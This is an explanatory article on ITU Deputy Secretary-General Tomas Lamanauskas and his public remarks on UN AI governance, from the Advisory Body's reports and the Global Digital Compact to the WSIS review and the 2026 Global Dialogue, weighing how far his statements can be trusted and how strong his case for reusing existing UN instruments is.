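# Tomas Lamanauskas on the Global Digital Compact, the UN's AI Advisory Body and the UN dialogue on AI

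## Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU and the UN initiatives on AI

Tomas Lamanauskas is a Lithuanian official who has been Deputy Secretary-General of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) since January 2023. ITU is the UN agency for digital technologies. Governments founded it in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals, and it now has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies and universities. Countries use ITU to share out radio spectrum and satellite orbits and to agree on technical standards. These standards are normally voluntary specifications that let products and systems work together or let people test them in the same way. ITU also helps poorer countries get online.

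During his term, the UN was deciding what to do about AI. Between October 2023 and July 2026, a group of outside experts wrote two reports on the subject, governments adopted a global agreement on digital policy, and the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a recurring international meeting. Lamanauskas commented publicly on each step on behalf of the ITU, which was offering to do part of the work, though he was not one of the experts and had no vote in the Assembly.

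### His career and his office

Lamanauskas's career before he became ITU deputy secretary-general included work in the telecoms industry. Capacity's *Former Veon executive is ITU deputy secretary-general* (2022) reports that he was group director of public policy at Veon, a multinational mobile operator, for more than three years from January 2016. Member states elected him at ITU's conference in Bucharest on 29 September 2022. He won in a single round with 105 votes, 16 more than he needed, according to the official result (ITU, 2022). Chaesub Lee of South Korea received 59 votes and Gisa Fuatai Purcell of Samoa 12.

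Most UN agencies have one elected head, but ITU has five elected officials: a Secretary-General, a deputy, and the directors of its three bureaux, for radio, standards and development. Member states choose them by secret ballot, with one vote for each state that has paid its dues, according to ITU's guide to the election process.

Unlike ITU's three directors, the deputy has no bureau or field of his own. When Lamanauskas was elected, ITU (2022) described the job as a key executive role in which he would assist the new Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States. Under ITU's constitution, the deputy answers to the Secretary-General, takes on the tasks she gives him and stands in for her when she is away. So when Lamanauskas discussed ITU's standards in his remarks on AI, he was describing the work of a bureau directed by another elected official, Seizo Onoe of Japan. He could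 explain and promote that work, but his job gave him no authority of his own over it.

The office was also politically contested. In the same week in 2022, Bogdan-Martin beat a Russian candidate, Rashid Ismailov, by 139 votes to 25. Ismailov had run VimpelCom, Veon's Russian arm, so two men from the same corporate group stood for the top two posts that year. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, describes ITU in this period as part of a larger dispute over who should govern the internet. The United States and its allies wanted to keep a multistakeholder system, involving companies, engineers, academics and civil society as well as governments. Russia and China wanted governments in charge. Alexander was the career official who managed Washington's side of the contested handover of the domain-name system, and she writes as a partisan of the first camp. But her outline of the two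 camps helps explain why a word like "multistakeholder" is never quite neutral at ITU.

### The election in Doha and the end of his term

ITU's member states chose his successor at their next conference, in Doha in November 2026. He is Adel Darwish of Bahrain.

Lamanauskas did not stand in that election, though he was eligible to: ITU's elected officials may serve two four-year terms in a post, and he had served one. ITU's *Elections* lists three candidates for Deputy Secretary-General: Carlos Baigorri of Brazil, Stephen Bereaux of the Bahamas, and Darwish. It does not list Lamanauskas for that post or for any of the other four, which he could also have sought.

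Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The contest for deputy was closer. A candidate needs more than half of the valid votes, and if nobody gets that in three ballots, the top two go to a fourth. The post was still open on the morning of 13 November, when The Peninsula published *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy’s election heads to third round* (2026). A day later, Akhbar Al-Khaleej's *وزير المواصلات يهنئ القيادة بفوز عادل درويش بمنصب نائب الأمين العام* (2026) reported that Adel Darwish had won. It carried congratulations from Bahrain's telecommunications minister, who pointed to Darwish's time as head of ITU's regional office for the Arab states. The Bahraini paper wrote of wide international support for Darwish, but the race needed at least three ballots.

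Lamanauskas's term almost certainly ends on 31 December 2026. Before the conference, ITU expected the new team to start on 1 January 2027, but delegates could choose another date, and sitting officials stay in office until the new team starts. In early December 2026, he is still Deputy Secretary-General.

### Why a telecommunications official spoke about AI

ITU had been working on AI for some years before Lamanauskas arrived. Since 2017 it has run AI for Good, a summit in Geneva on uses of the technology. The Bucharest conference that elected him also passed Resolution 214, ITU's first plenipotentiary resolution on AI. In it, member states asked the agency to work on AI as it relates to telecommunications and information technology. This limited mandate does not make ITU the UN's regulator of AI, a role no agency has.

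His job coordinating the UN agencies' work on AI better explains his prominence. Each agency had begun to deal with AI in its own field: UNESCO on ethics and education, the World Health Organization on medicine, and the International Labour Organization on work. In 2020 the agencies set up an internal group, the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, to keep these efforts from conflicting, and put ITU and UNESCO in charge of it. Lamanauskas led it for ITU. His counterpart at UNESCO was Gabriela Ramos, then its Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences.

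The members of the group are agencies, not governments. They can share information, write joint papers and agree who does what, but they cannot make rules for companies or countries, or create new institutions. So Lamanauskas knew well what the UN system already did on AI but had very little power over what it would do next. His argument that the UN should use the rules and bodies it already has may be right, but he had a stake in it, because his task was to coordinate those bodies and his employer was one of them.

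### From the Advisory Body to the Global Dialogue

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served as individuals rather than as delegates. Guterres asked them how the world should govern AI and what part the UN should play.

In December 2023, the Advisory Body published an interim report that set out guiding principles and listed seven functions that international governance of AI would have to perform, from assessing where the technology was heading to holding people accountable. The report mostly left open which institutions would perform them. After nine months of consultation, the Advisory Body published a final report with concrete proposals in September 2024.

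Both reports have the same title, *Governing AI for Humanity*. This is a trap for anyone who reads the remarks of the period. An official who praised or doubted "the Advisory Body's report" in the spring of 2024 can only have meant the interim one, since the other did not yet exist, and it would be a mistake to take the remark as a view on any proposal that first appeared in September. The number seven makes things worse, because the seven functions of the interim report are not the seven recommendations of the final one. The recommendations were:

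1. An international scientific panel on AI, to give governments an independent reading of the evidence.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year, for governments and others to compare their approaches.
3. An AI standards exchange, in which standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a register of definitions and standards and look for gaps.
4. A capacity development network, to link training centres and give more countries access to expertise, computing power and data.
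5. A global fund for AI, to help countries that cannot afford the means to build or use it.
6. A global AI data framework, with common principles for handling the data on which developers train AI systems.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat, small and reporting to the Secretary-General, to support and connect the rest.

The third sits closest to ITU's traditional business.

Later in September 2024, at a summit in New York, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact. The Compact, annexed to a longer text called the Pact for the Future, is a political agreement on digital policy and is not legally binding. Only one of its five objectives concerns AI; the others cover digital divides, the digital economy, safety and human rights online, and data governance. Diplomats had been negotiating drafts for months, so the date of a statement matters here, as it does with the two reports.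 Anything Lamanauskas said about the Compact before that September was about an unfinished text, or about what he hoped the finished one would contain.

In the AI section of the Compact, governments committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, the first two items on the Advisory Body's list. The General Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts for the UN. They summarise existing research and do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a UN meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss how to govern AI but cannot pass binding rules. It was first held in Geneva in July 2026.

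A much older process, the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), runs alongside these initiatives. The summit met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, when the main issues were internet access and who should run the internet's core systems. By the end of the Tunis meeting, governments had agreed on commitments, divided by theme among the UN agencies, and on a follow-up process that still continues and includes a yearly forum in Geneva that ITU helps to organise. The General Assembly held a twenty-year review of the process in December 2025. Officials use "WSIS" for both the original summit and everything that grew out of it, usually without saying which they mean. WSIS had already covered much of what the Compact covers, so there was a question from the start about whether the UN needed a second process.

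### How far to trust the record

Lamanauskas's views on these matters survive in speeches, panel discussions and interviews, and the quality of the evidence varies a good deal.

His prepared statements are the most exact source because they give his words as he or his office wrote them. They are also the most careful, since a deputy rarely drafts a speech for a UN meeting without help from the institution. He may have departed from the text when speaking.

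The panel discussions are livelier, because he was answering questions and sometimes other speakers. Many of them exist as transcripts made by speech-recognition software and not edited by a person. Such software most often gets names and acronyms wrong, and this subject is full of acronyms. "WSIS", which people in Geneva pronounce roughly "wissis", is easily lost. The software also drops small words, and a missing "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. The general line of an answer is usually reliable, but a single striking phrase is less so, and is credible only where the surrounding sentences support it.

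Press accounts have been through a human editor, but the reporter chose which remarks to keep and often left out the question that prompted them. Words in quotation marks are fairly good evidence of what was said, while a paraphrase is evidence of what the reporter understood.

ITU's press releases and Bogdan-Martin's speeches are a separate record from Lamanauskas's own statements. She leads ITU and he worked under her, so they probably agree on most subjects, but her statements can't be attributed to him just because they worked for the same organisation.

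Even a perfect transcript would be a poor guide to what Lamanauskas himself thinks. As an elected official of ITU, he works for its member states collectively. The ITU constitution forbids him to take instructions from any single government, including Lithuania's, so his remarks are not Lithuanian policy. But he speaks within the mandate that the members have given the agency, and almost all of them are the same governments that adopted the Compact and, by consensus, resolution 79/325. He could hardly tell an audience that they had made a mistake. If he welcomed the Compact, any ITU deputy would have done the same, whatever their private opinion. His silence on a weak point would be no better a guide, because officials in his position routinely leave such things unsaid.

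His remarks are therefore good evidence of what a senior ITU official was prepared to argue in public and what he offered on the agency's behalf, but not of his private opinion. The passages where his job did not determine his answer are more revealing, such as those where he ranked one priority above another or admitted a difficulty he could have passed over.

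## The Advisory Body's report and the case for using existing UN rules

On 19 June 2024, Lamanauskas gave a keynote on AI in Vilnius at EuroDIG, a yearly European conference on internet governance. Two UN groups were then working on how to govern AI. He said his own Inter-Agency Working Group was internal to the UN and complemented the Advisory Body, which consisted of independent outside experts. The speech is available as a machine transcript, EuroDIG's *Tomas Lamanauskas* (2024), which apparently garbles a mention of ChatGPT but is clear enough on the two groups.

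The difference affects how to read each group's work, because officials who coordinate UN agencies have reason to show how much the agencies already do, while outside experts can more easily point out what is missing. In 2024 the two groups looked at largely the same list of UN rules, which the officials saw as a strong foundation for governing AI and the experts saw as a set of ad hoc responses.

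Lamanauskas's view of the Advisory Body's own work is less clear. He did not assess its interim report when he spoke in Vilnius, six months after it came out. He came a little closer to doing so in March 2024, at a meeting where senior officials of the UN agencies coordinate policy. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024), the official summary of the meeting, paraphrases the speakers. A member of the Advisory Body, Philip Thigo, described the interim report, and then Lamanauskas and his UNESCO counterpart, Gabriela Ramos, presented a draft white paper from their own group. Other officials remarked that the draft fitted well with the interim report, but the summary does not attribute this view to Lamanauskas. He said that the white paper had identified gaps, for example in international security,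 and he urged the agencies to move quickly.

ITU was on good terms with the experts. In a June 2024 briefing for its Council, it noted that it had hosted some of them in Geneva that March. Hosting them did not mean that ITU endorsed their work, and Lamanauskas spoke in Vilnius three months before the final report came out.

### The risks he named

In Vilnius he began with disinformation and deepfakes, in a year when about half the world's population was going to the polls. He then turned to gender bias, which he said a global study had found in about 45% of AI systems, and the use of AI on the battlefield. Later he added the electricity and water that data centres consume.

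He also said that fears of an existential threat ("think of the Terminator") were growing. He said that many people had these fears and that there was much discussion about "whether they're real or not", but he took no position himself.

He spent much longer on what he called the AI divide. He said being left out of AI was one of the greatest risks for many people and countries, and pointed to the 2.6 billion people still offline. UN agencies had much the same priorities. When the Working Group surveyed them for its *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, 2024), most put data bias, discrimination and the digital divide among the top three risks for the UN to address. The agencies wrote only that the UN should consider further whether it had a role in addressing existential risk.

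The outside experts were hardly bolder in their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). They recalled meeting people who feared human extinction, said they did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, and kept to the near term. Lamanauskas's vagueness was thus more or less the UN's common position in 2024. Since that position left the question open, an official who took the danger seriously had some room to say so, but he did not use it.

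### What the white paper counted

The white paper came out of a request in October 2023 from two committees of the Chief Executives Board, where the heads of UN agencies meet under the Secretary-General. The committees wanted to know which existing UN rules and institutions could help govern AI. The Working Group, with more than 40 member bodies, sent a questionnaire to 57 UN entities, received 45 replies and interviewed ten of the respondents. Its members shared early findings with the Advisory Body's co-chairs that December. In his speeches of May and June 2024, Lamanauskas described an unedited advance text, *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), which the agencies' programme committee had approved on 16 April. The official version followed in August.

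The paper covers three areas:

- existing UN rules and policies that could apply to AI;
- the functions that international institutions perform, such as building scientific consensus, setting norms and monitoring compliance;
- lessons from how UN bodies work, including how they involve outsiders and how fast they can act.

Lamanauskas mostly cited one figure from the first of these, that the UN already had more than 50 "instruments" for AI. In UN usage, an instrument can be a treaty that binds every state that ratifies it or a guidance document that nobody has to follow. The white paper's annex includes the Convention against Torture and the Berne Convention on copyright, but also an index of AI readiness in Latin America, a website on children's data and a guide to lean manufacturing called "Digital Kaizen". More than 100 ITU technical standards appear as a single entry. The entries came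 from the agencies' own survey answers, and the Working Group warned that it had not assessed the quality of the instruments or classified them legally. The annex marks the Sendai Framework on disaster risk as binding, for example, although it is a voluntary agreement.

In Vilnius, Lamanauskas said that around half of the instruments applied directly to AI and the rest to closely related areas such as data and cybersecurity. The Advisory Body later found a similar split when it sorted a February draft of the list into 29 documents specifically about AI and 27 instruments in other fields that may apply to it. In the official annex, however, only about 20 of some 70 entries are in the column for instruments on AI itself. The total is therefore a fair sign of how many UN agencies had taken an interest in AI, but a poor measure of how much law there was.

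### The argument from slow treaties

Lamanauskas used the count in an argument that he made twice within a month. On 29 May 2024 he closed AI Governance Day, a meeting for ministers and regulators that ITU held in Geneva before its AI for Good summit. According to the machine transcript in Digital Watch's *From principles to implementation* (2024), he said that if people waited for treaties, or sometimes even for ordinary legislation, "technology will always overtake us". In Vilnius he said that the slowness of international law "only underscores the need to leverage existing instruments and governance structures". Put together, the argument runs like this:

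1. AI develops faster than governments can negotiate treaties or build institutions, especially ones that cover the whole world.
2. The UN system already has more than 50 instruments that bear on AI.
3. Governments and agencies can apply these instruments to AI as it now exists.
4. They should therefore use them rather than wait for new ones.

The Working Group had made much of this argument before Lamanauskas did. One recommendation in the white paper contrasts the fast pace of technology with the slow process of making international law, in nearly the words he used in Vilnius. The agencies wrote only that governments should take the contrast into account, while Lamanauskas made it the reason for relying on what the UN already had.

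Lamanauskas named "one notable exception" to the slowness of international law, the convention on AI that the Council of Europe had adopted on 17 May 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and its Secretary General was at the conference. According to the Advisory Body, the drafting ran from 2022 to 2024, which is quick for a treaty. Even so, ChatGPT came out during those two years and changed the subject of the negotiations, and the convention binds only the states that ratify it. The exception does little to weaken his argument. It shows that a mostly European group can agree on a text in about two years, and he had said that the problem was worst for agreements covering the whole world.

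It is less clear that slowness supports his conclusion. If a treaty takes many years, governments have a reason to use other tools in the meantime, but an equally good reason to start negotiating early. International law also varies in speed. The Working Group's examples include the Maritime Labour Convention, under which states can accept later amendments by not opting out, and a fast-track procedure at ITU that can approve a technical standard in as little as five weeks. Governments could negotiate a general treaty on AI once and put the details in annexes that are easy to change. Existing institutions can be slow too. The agencies conceded that an international standard sometimes takes several years to introduce, test and adopt.

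The white paper's best evidence that old instruments can be applied to AI concerns child abuse images. A UN protocol against child pornography does not mention AI, but in 2019 the committee that oversees it issued guidelines encouraging states to outlaw such material even when the children depicted do not exist. The Working Group pointed out that this bears directly on synthetic images such as deepfakes. Nobody had to renegotiate the protocol, and the committee acted years before image generators were in wide use. The example shows that the approach Lamanauskas had in mind can work.

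It worked there because the harm was specific and the treaty already condemned it. That is not true of most of the list. According to the Advisory Body, 23 of the 27 instruments from other fields are binding, but someone would have to interpret what they mean for AI. None of the 29 documents written specifically about AI is binding. Adding the two groups together to get "more than 50" hides this difference.

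The UN agencies for civil aviation, shipping and health have no legal power to enforce their standards, but many countries write those standards into national law. The United States, for example, can refuse entry to a flight that does not meet the aviation agency's standards. National regulators provide the enforcement, and in aviation it rests on decades of agreement about what safety means. The Working Group acknowledged that countries did not yet agree on what safety means for AI. It also found that, beyond voluntary efforts to record incidents, there was no internationally coordinated channel for people harmed by AI to seek redress.

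### The gaps the Advisory Body found

The outside experts on the Advisory Body had already made part of Lamanauskas's argument in the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023). They wrote that the UN Charter, human rights law and other international law already applied to AI, but that gaps remained and closing them would require new functions and new institutional arrangements. Their final report sorts these gaps into three kinds.

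One is representation. The experts examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the G7's and the Council of Europe's, and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. This supports Lamanauskas's case more than it weakens it, because nearly every state has a seat at the UN. For example, 193 states adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021.

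The Advisory Body's finding on coordination is more awkward for Lamanauskas, because coordinating the UN agencies' work on AI was his own group's job. Some of the finding concerns standards bodies and regional groups that work separately, but the experts also criticised the UN itself. From the Working Group's inventory, they concluded that the agencies' responses to AI had developed field by field "without an overarching strategy". No UN agency dealt with AI comprehensively, and each dealt mainly with one kind of ministry, such as telecommunications for ITU and education for UNESCO. The agencies seem to have seen the problem too. At the March meeting where he presented the draft, the committee asked his group to propose ways to improve coordination.

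The third gap is implementation, the difference between what governments and companies promise and what they do. The experts wanted more accountability, and money for countries that cannot afford computing power or expertise. A longer list of instruments would not meet the need for money, which they put at between $350 million and $1 billion a year. They found no existing fund with the scale or mandate to meet it.

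All seven of the Advisory Body's recommendations call for something new, but a defender of Lamanauskas can fairly reply that the new things were small. In its press release on the report, dated 19 September 2024, the United Nations described "light institutional mechanisms to complement existing efforts". The proposed AI office would draw on existing UN bodies wherever possible and borrow some of its staff from agencies such as ITU. The experts discussed a full international agency for AI but did not recommend one, though they said this might change if the risks became more acute. They also thought the agencies' scattered work could become an efficient way to govern AI in particular fields if it were properly coordinated.

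This reply works if Lamanauskas meant only that governments should use existing rules while they build new ones, which he probably did. In Geneva he said outright that the world still had to build global governance of AI, but pragmatically. In Vilnius he went a little further and hoped he had shown that there was "enough to leverage" in the UN system. The Advisory Body's experts, who had read the same list, agreed with him if he meant enough to make a start, but not if he meant that the UN needed little else.

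Neither approach provides a means of enforcement. Participants in the Advisory Body's consultations said that stronger functions such as verification and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that the case for them had not yet been made. If governments later want enforcement, they will have to negotiate those obligations, the slow process that Lamanauskas hoped not to wait for.

### Health and frontier models

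His argument works well for health. In Geneva, Lamanauskas said that experts in health, agriculture and transport should govern AI within their own fields, alongside general frameworks such as UNESCO's, and this is sensible advice for a program that reads cancer scans. The annex to the white paper lists three World Health Organization (WHO) documents on AI, covering ethics, regulation, and the evidence that developers of AI-based medical devices should produce, including how to monitor a product after it goes on sale. None is binding, but many countries already have an authority that decides which medical devices may be sold, and it can use the guidance without waiting for a treaty. WHO also knows how to take technical advice from companies while keeping them out of the final decision.

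No title in the annex refers to general-purpose frontier models. These are the most capable AI systems, such as those behind the leading chatbots, and companies build them for a wide range of uses. UNESCO's Recommendation comes closest, since it covers all AI systems from research to disposal, but it is not binding and it predates ChatGPT. UNESCO also has guidance on generative AI for schools and researchers. The examples given for ITU's standards concern telecommunications networks and smart cities. Human rights treaties apply, but they bind states, while companies build the models. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, including any designed with the help of AI, but it does not set out how developers should test a model before release.

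The Working Group wrote that regulators cannot foresee everything a general-purpose model might do, which makes it difficult to set safety thresholds. It saw a case for globally coordinated minimum safety standards and certification, particularly for high-risk systems. Those standards were not among the 50 instruments, so somebody would still have to write them and governments would have to agree on them.

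## The Global Digital Compact, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Three months after Lamanauskas said in Vilnius that there was "enough to leverage" in the UN system, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact and partly agreed with him. They chose to work through the forums that had grown out of WSIS for most digital policy, but decided to create a new scientific panel and a global dialogue for AI.

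### What governments agreed in the Compact

In the Compact's AI section, governments committed to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. They planned to hold the dialogue alongside existing UN conferences so that it would not need its own summit. They also wanted ideas on how to pay for AI training in poorer countries. The UN presented Guterres's report on voluntary financing a year later, according to IISD (2025), a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

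At a meeting in July 2025, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, summed up the provisions on WSIS. He said governments had strongly endorsed the WSIS principles at the outset of the Compact. He added that they wanted to avoid extra reporting channels and rely on existing mechanisms, such as the WSIS Forum and the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy.

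Without some coordination between the two processes, an agency that connects schools could end up reporting the same project twice and defending it at two sets of meetings.

### His statement of April 2025

On 9 April 2025, Lamanauskas addressed the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which oversees the follow-up to WSIS across the UN system, in a three-minute video message. In the prepared text, *Implementation of WSIS Outcomes by ITU* (Lamanauskas, 2025), he says that the Compact "calls – rightly – for building on the WSIS processes and forums". "Rightly" is his only judgement on the Compact in the message, and it was an easy one to make because he was praising governments for keeping forums that his own agency helps to run.

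He then mentioned a matrix linking the objectives of the Compact to the WSIS action lines, the eleven themes into which governments had divided the work of WSIS. He said "we have developed" the matrix, but did not make clear whether he meant ITU or the UN Group on the Information Society, a group of nearly 50 UN organisations for which ITU provides the secretariat. An agency can use such a matrix to see which of the new commitments its existing work already covers. The matrix is less helpful for commitments that match none of the action lines. Governments wrote the action lines in 2003, and none of them is about AI.

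He pointed out that 12.4% of the world's population was online in 2003 and 68% in 2024, and said this "one metric shows the transformation enabled by WSIS". But the figures do not show how much WSIS contributed. Over the same years, companies built mobile networks and phones became cheap, and billions of people would surely have gone online without any UN process.

### The case for reuse in July 2025

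He made the argument at greater length in Geneva on 7 July 2025, in a 45-minute session that Digital Watch's *Bridging Visions* (2025) records. The subject was how to fit the Compact together with the General Assembly's coming review of WSIS. The ambassadors of Kenya and Albania, who were leading the negotiations on the review, had come to listen, so the speakers were in effect lobbying them. Lamanauskas arrived late from another event and spoke last. In the machine transcript from UN DESA, the UN's department for economic and social affairs, "multistakeholder" apparently becomes "military colder", but his argument is easy to follow:

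1. What matters in digital policy is whether it changes life in communities. Procedures for reviewing it are "only important when they deliver these results".
2. Over twenty years, the WSIS process has built up the means to deliver them, including yearly forums, a group of about 50 UN agencies and a database of some 15,000 projects.
3. The Compact goes further than WSIS on AI and data governance, and the UN needs to push ahead in those areas.
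4. It should reuse the existing frameworks, meetings and reporting to do so.

His examples came from a prize ceremony that morning, where 19 winners and 92 runners-up had presented projects such as health services for remote communities. He also proposed using an existing data hub on digital statistics for reporting on the Compact.

Lamanauskas's remarks about trust were more persuasive than his numbers. He said that civil society participants had to sit on the floor at the 2003 summit. When he first worked for ITU, about ten years before the session, he went to civil society meetings where people "were not friendly to me". Since then, he said, ITU and civil society had learned to work together, though they did not always agree. He warned that letting civil society speak for a few minutes does not make a process multistakeholder. A new institution would have to build these relationships again,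 which is a real disadvantage.

The argument is weaker for AI. The prize-winning projects show that people in the WSIS process can spread useful technology, but governing AI also requires independent judgement about how dangerous systems are and bargaining between governments competing to build them. A health service in a remote village doesn't show that the WSIS forums can do either. Lamanauskas came close to conceding this when he said the Compact pushed the UN into areas where "we were not going that far before".

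### What Kleiner, Jelassi and Gill said

All the speakers were against duplication, as speakers at the UN generally are, but they did not have quite the same thing in mind.

Thibaut Kleiner, a director at the European Commission, proposed a roadmap for each WSIS action line that included the Compact's principles, so that there would be "one conversation". This is close to the matrix that Lamanauskas had mentioned in April, but more demanding, because a roadmap is a plan of work rather than just a record of where two lists overlap. Unlike Lamanauskas, Kleiner also warned that the WSIS review should not set up frameworks that overlapped with the UN's existing processes on AI and data governance. He seems to have meant that WSIS would sometimes have to stay out of a subject to avoid duplication.

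Tawfik Jelassi of UNESCO doubted that there was a shared vision of the digital future to put into practice. He argued that only states have the legitimacy to set norms, but that they should not decide alone on matters that affect everyone. He proposed a hybrid approach and cited UNESCO's 2023 guidelines on digital platforms as a precedent. UNESCO involved the companies and civil society from the first day, and its member states endorsed the result afterwards. Lamanauskas also wanted governments and civil society to take part in the same discussions, but he did not explain who would decide what.

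Gill agreed that the UN should use what it already had. But he called the Compact's new processes on AI and data "necessary additionalities", because some problems cut across security, human rights and development and need more involvement from governments. He also hoped that diplomats would not use the WSIS review to weaken the Compact's more progressive language. His position was probably compatible with that of Lamanauskas, but Gill was mainly defending the new parts of the Compact, while Lamanauskas was mainly defending what already existed.

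### ITU's interest, and the review of December 2025

ITU had an institutional interest in the UN reusing existing channels. It organises the WSIS Forum with UNESCO and two other UN bodies, and it runs AI for Good. Both events matter more when the UN sends more work through such channels. In August 2025, ITU reported on its work for the Compact. CADE's *ITU outlines progress on Global Digital Compact implementation* lists Giga, a continuing project with UNICEF to connect schools to the internet, among the projects ITU reported.

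The other UN speakers also had interests at stake. UNESCO leads the work on six of the eleven action lines. Gill heads a newer office, which the General Assembly has mandated to strengthen coordination on digital technology across the UN, so he had reason to stress the new processes.

Lamanauskas may still be right. The commission's secretary, Angel González Sanz, told the session that two years of consultations had produced a clear consensus for building on WSIS, and the European Commission, which runs none of these forums, took much the same view. Lamanauskas's interest is a better reason to distrust his emphasis than his conclusion. For example, in opening remarks three days later, he said of the UN Group on the Information Society that "we don't just meet once a year, we actually deliver", but did not name anything it had delivered (Digital Watch, *United Nations High-Level Leaders' Dialogue*,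 2025).

The General Assembly completed its review of WSIS in December 2025. Bogdan-Martin (2026), in *29th session of the Commission on Science and Technology for Sustainable Development*, said that member states had reaffirmed the original vision and extended until 2035 the mandate to deliver it. They also asked the UN Group on the Information Society to strengthen the financing of digital development, and ITU, the group's secretariat, is due to report on progress in 2027. In the review's outcome document, governments also made the Internet Governance Forum permanent.

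Lamanauskas and Gill each got most of what they had asked for. Governments chose to reuse existing structures for digital policy in general, but they had set up separate bodies for AI four months earlier, and the review did not merge those bodies into WSIS.

### What the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue may do

The United Nations' *FAQ* and the joint secretariat's own description give the powers of the two bodies under resolution 79/325 as follows:

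| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving as individuals | All member states, with companies, researchers, engineers and civil society |
| What it may do | Assess existing research in a yearly report; write shorter briefs on topics it chooses; update the General Assembly up to twice a year | Compare national approaches, share practices and look for common ground |
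| What it may not do | Set rules, enforce standards, prescribe policy or cover military AI | Regulate or enforce |
| Who supports it | Gill's office, with staff from ITU and UNESCO | ITU, UNESCO, Gill's office and the Secretary-General's own office |

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Scientific Panel. Guterres proposed 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality, and the Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. The members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

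In Vilnius, Lamanauskas listed the use of AI on the battlefield among the risks, but the Scientific Panel cannot study it because of the ban on military subjects.

When Guterres put forward the names, UN News' *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres* (2026) noted that such a large and varied group might struggle to agree. Gill replied that scientists from rival countries had worked together even during the Cold War. The experts produced a preliminary report in time for the Global Dialogue, in which they warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI systems' capabilities.

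ITU has a useful but limited role. It coordinated the joint secretariat with UNESCO for the first session of the Global Dialogue, which gave it a large part in the preparations. Its staff also give the Scientific Panel logistical and other support, but they do not direct the panel's research, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

### What Lamanauskas said about the two bodies

Lamanauskas seems to have said little in public about the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue. He made his main remarks on the Compact before the General Assembly created them, and in the July session he spoke of AI governance only in general terms.

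The nearest thing to a comment came on 10 July 2025, when he opened ITU's AI Governance Dialogue. It was separate from the UN's similarly named Global Dialogue on AI Governance and took place a year earlier. According to Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025), he said the ITU meeting aimed to "build on and complement" global processes on AI governance, and he described it as the most inclusive platform for AI governance because 76% of the participants came from developing countries.

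The two claims are in slight tension, because if ITU already had the most inclusive platform, it is not obvious why the UN needed another. One answer is that the Global Dialogue, under its mandate from the General Assembly, offers every government a seat, which is different from a share of participants. Lamanauskas did not discuss this difference.

Sources on other events add almost nothing. The Doha Forum's speaker page lists him in a session on governing technology for development but does not include his remarks. ITU's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) mentions "ITU leaders" at the February 2026 meeting but does not name him.

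Bogdan-Martin spoke for ITU at the opening of the Global Dialogue. In her remarks (Bogdan-Martin, 2026, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*), she recalled that the world had taken a decade to meet about the internet after it began arriving in homes. With AI, she said, the UN had "moved much faster", since it was ready to act three years after generative AI became mainstream. Her comparison is fair as a measure of how fast the UN can call a meeting, but her deputy, Lamanauskas, had complained in 2024 about how long governments take to agree on rules.

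### The first session, July 2026

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before AI for Good and in the same week as the WSIS Forum, which let delegates attend all three in one trip.

The secretariat had spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group that put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Lamanauskas had ranked the risks much as governments did, and had given by far the most time to the AI divide. Governments elect him, so this is unsurprising, but his priorities differed from those of most other groups that made submissions.

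The delegates discussed AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safety and human rights. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, called the lack of capacity to oversee AI one of the least-discussed divides. A country that cannot test a system cannot know whether it is safe for its own people, so for such countries building capacity is part of safety. Linda Bonyo, who heads a digital law organisation in Nairobi, complained that too many of these discussions take place in Geneva. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

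As its mandate required, the session produced discussion but no binding commitments. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News story carried by allAfrica, reports that Guterres later credited the session with including 111 countries that had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the fact that 193 states adopted UNESCO's Recommendation in 2021. He may have meant the smaller initiatives outside the UN, from which the Advisory Body had found 118 countries absent. If so, the Global Dialogue filled a gap that it had identified.

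### Talk without binding results

The obvious criticism is that a two-day meeting with no power to make rules will not change what AI companies do. Governments can send a minister to give a speech without taking on any new obligation. The meeting may even give them an excuse to put off harder negotiations while the technology advances.

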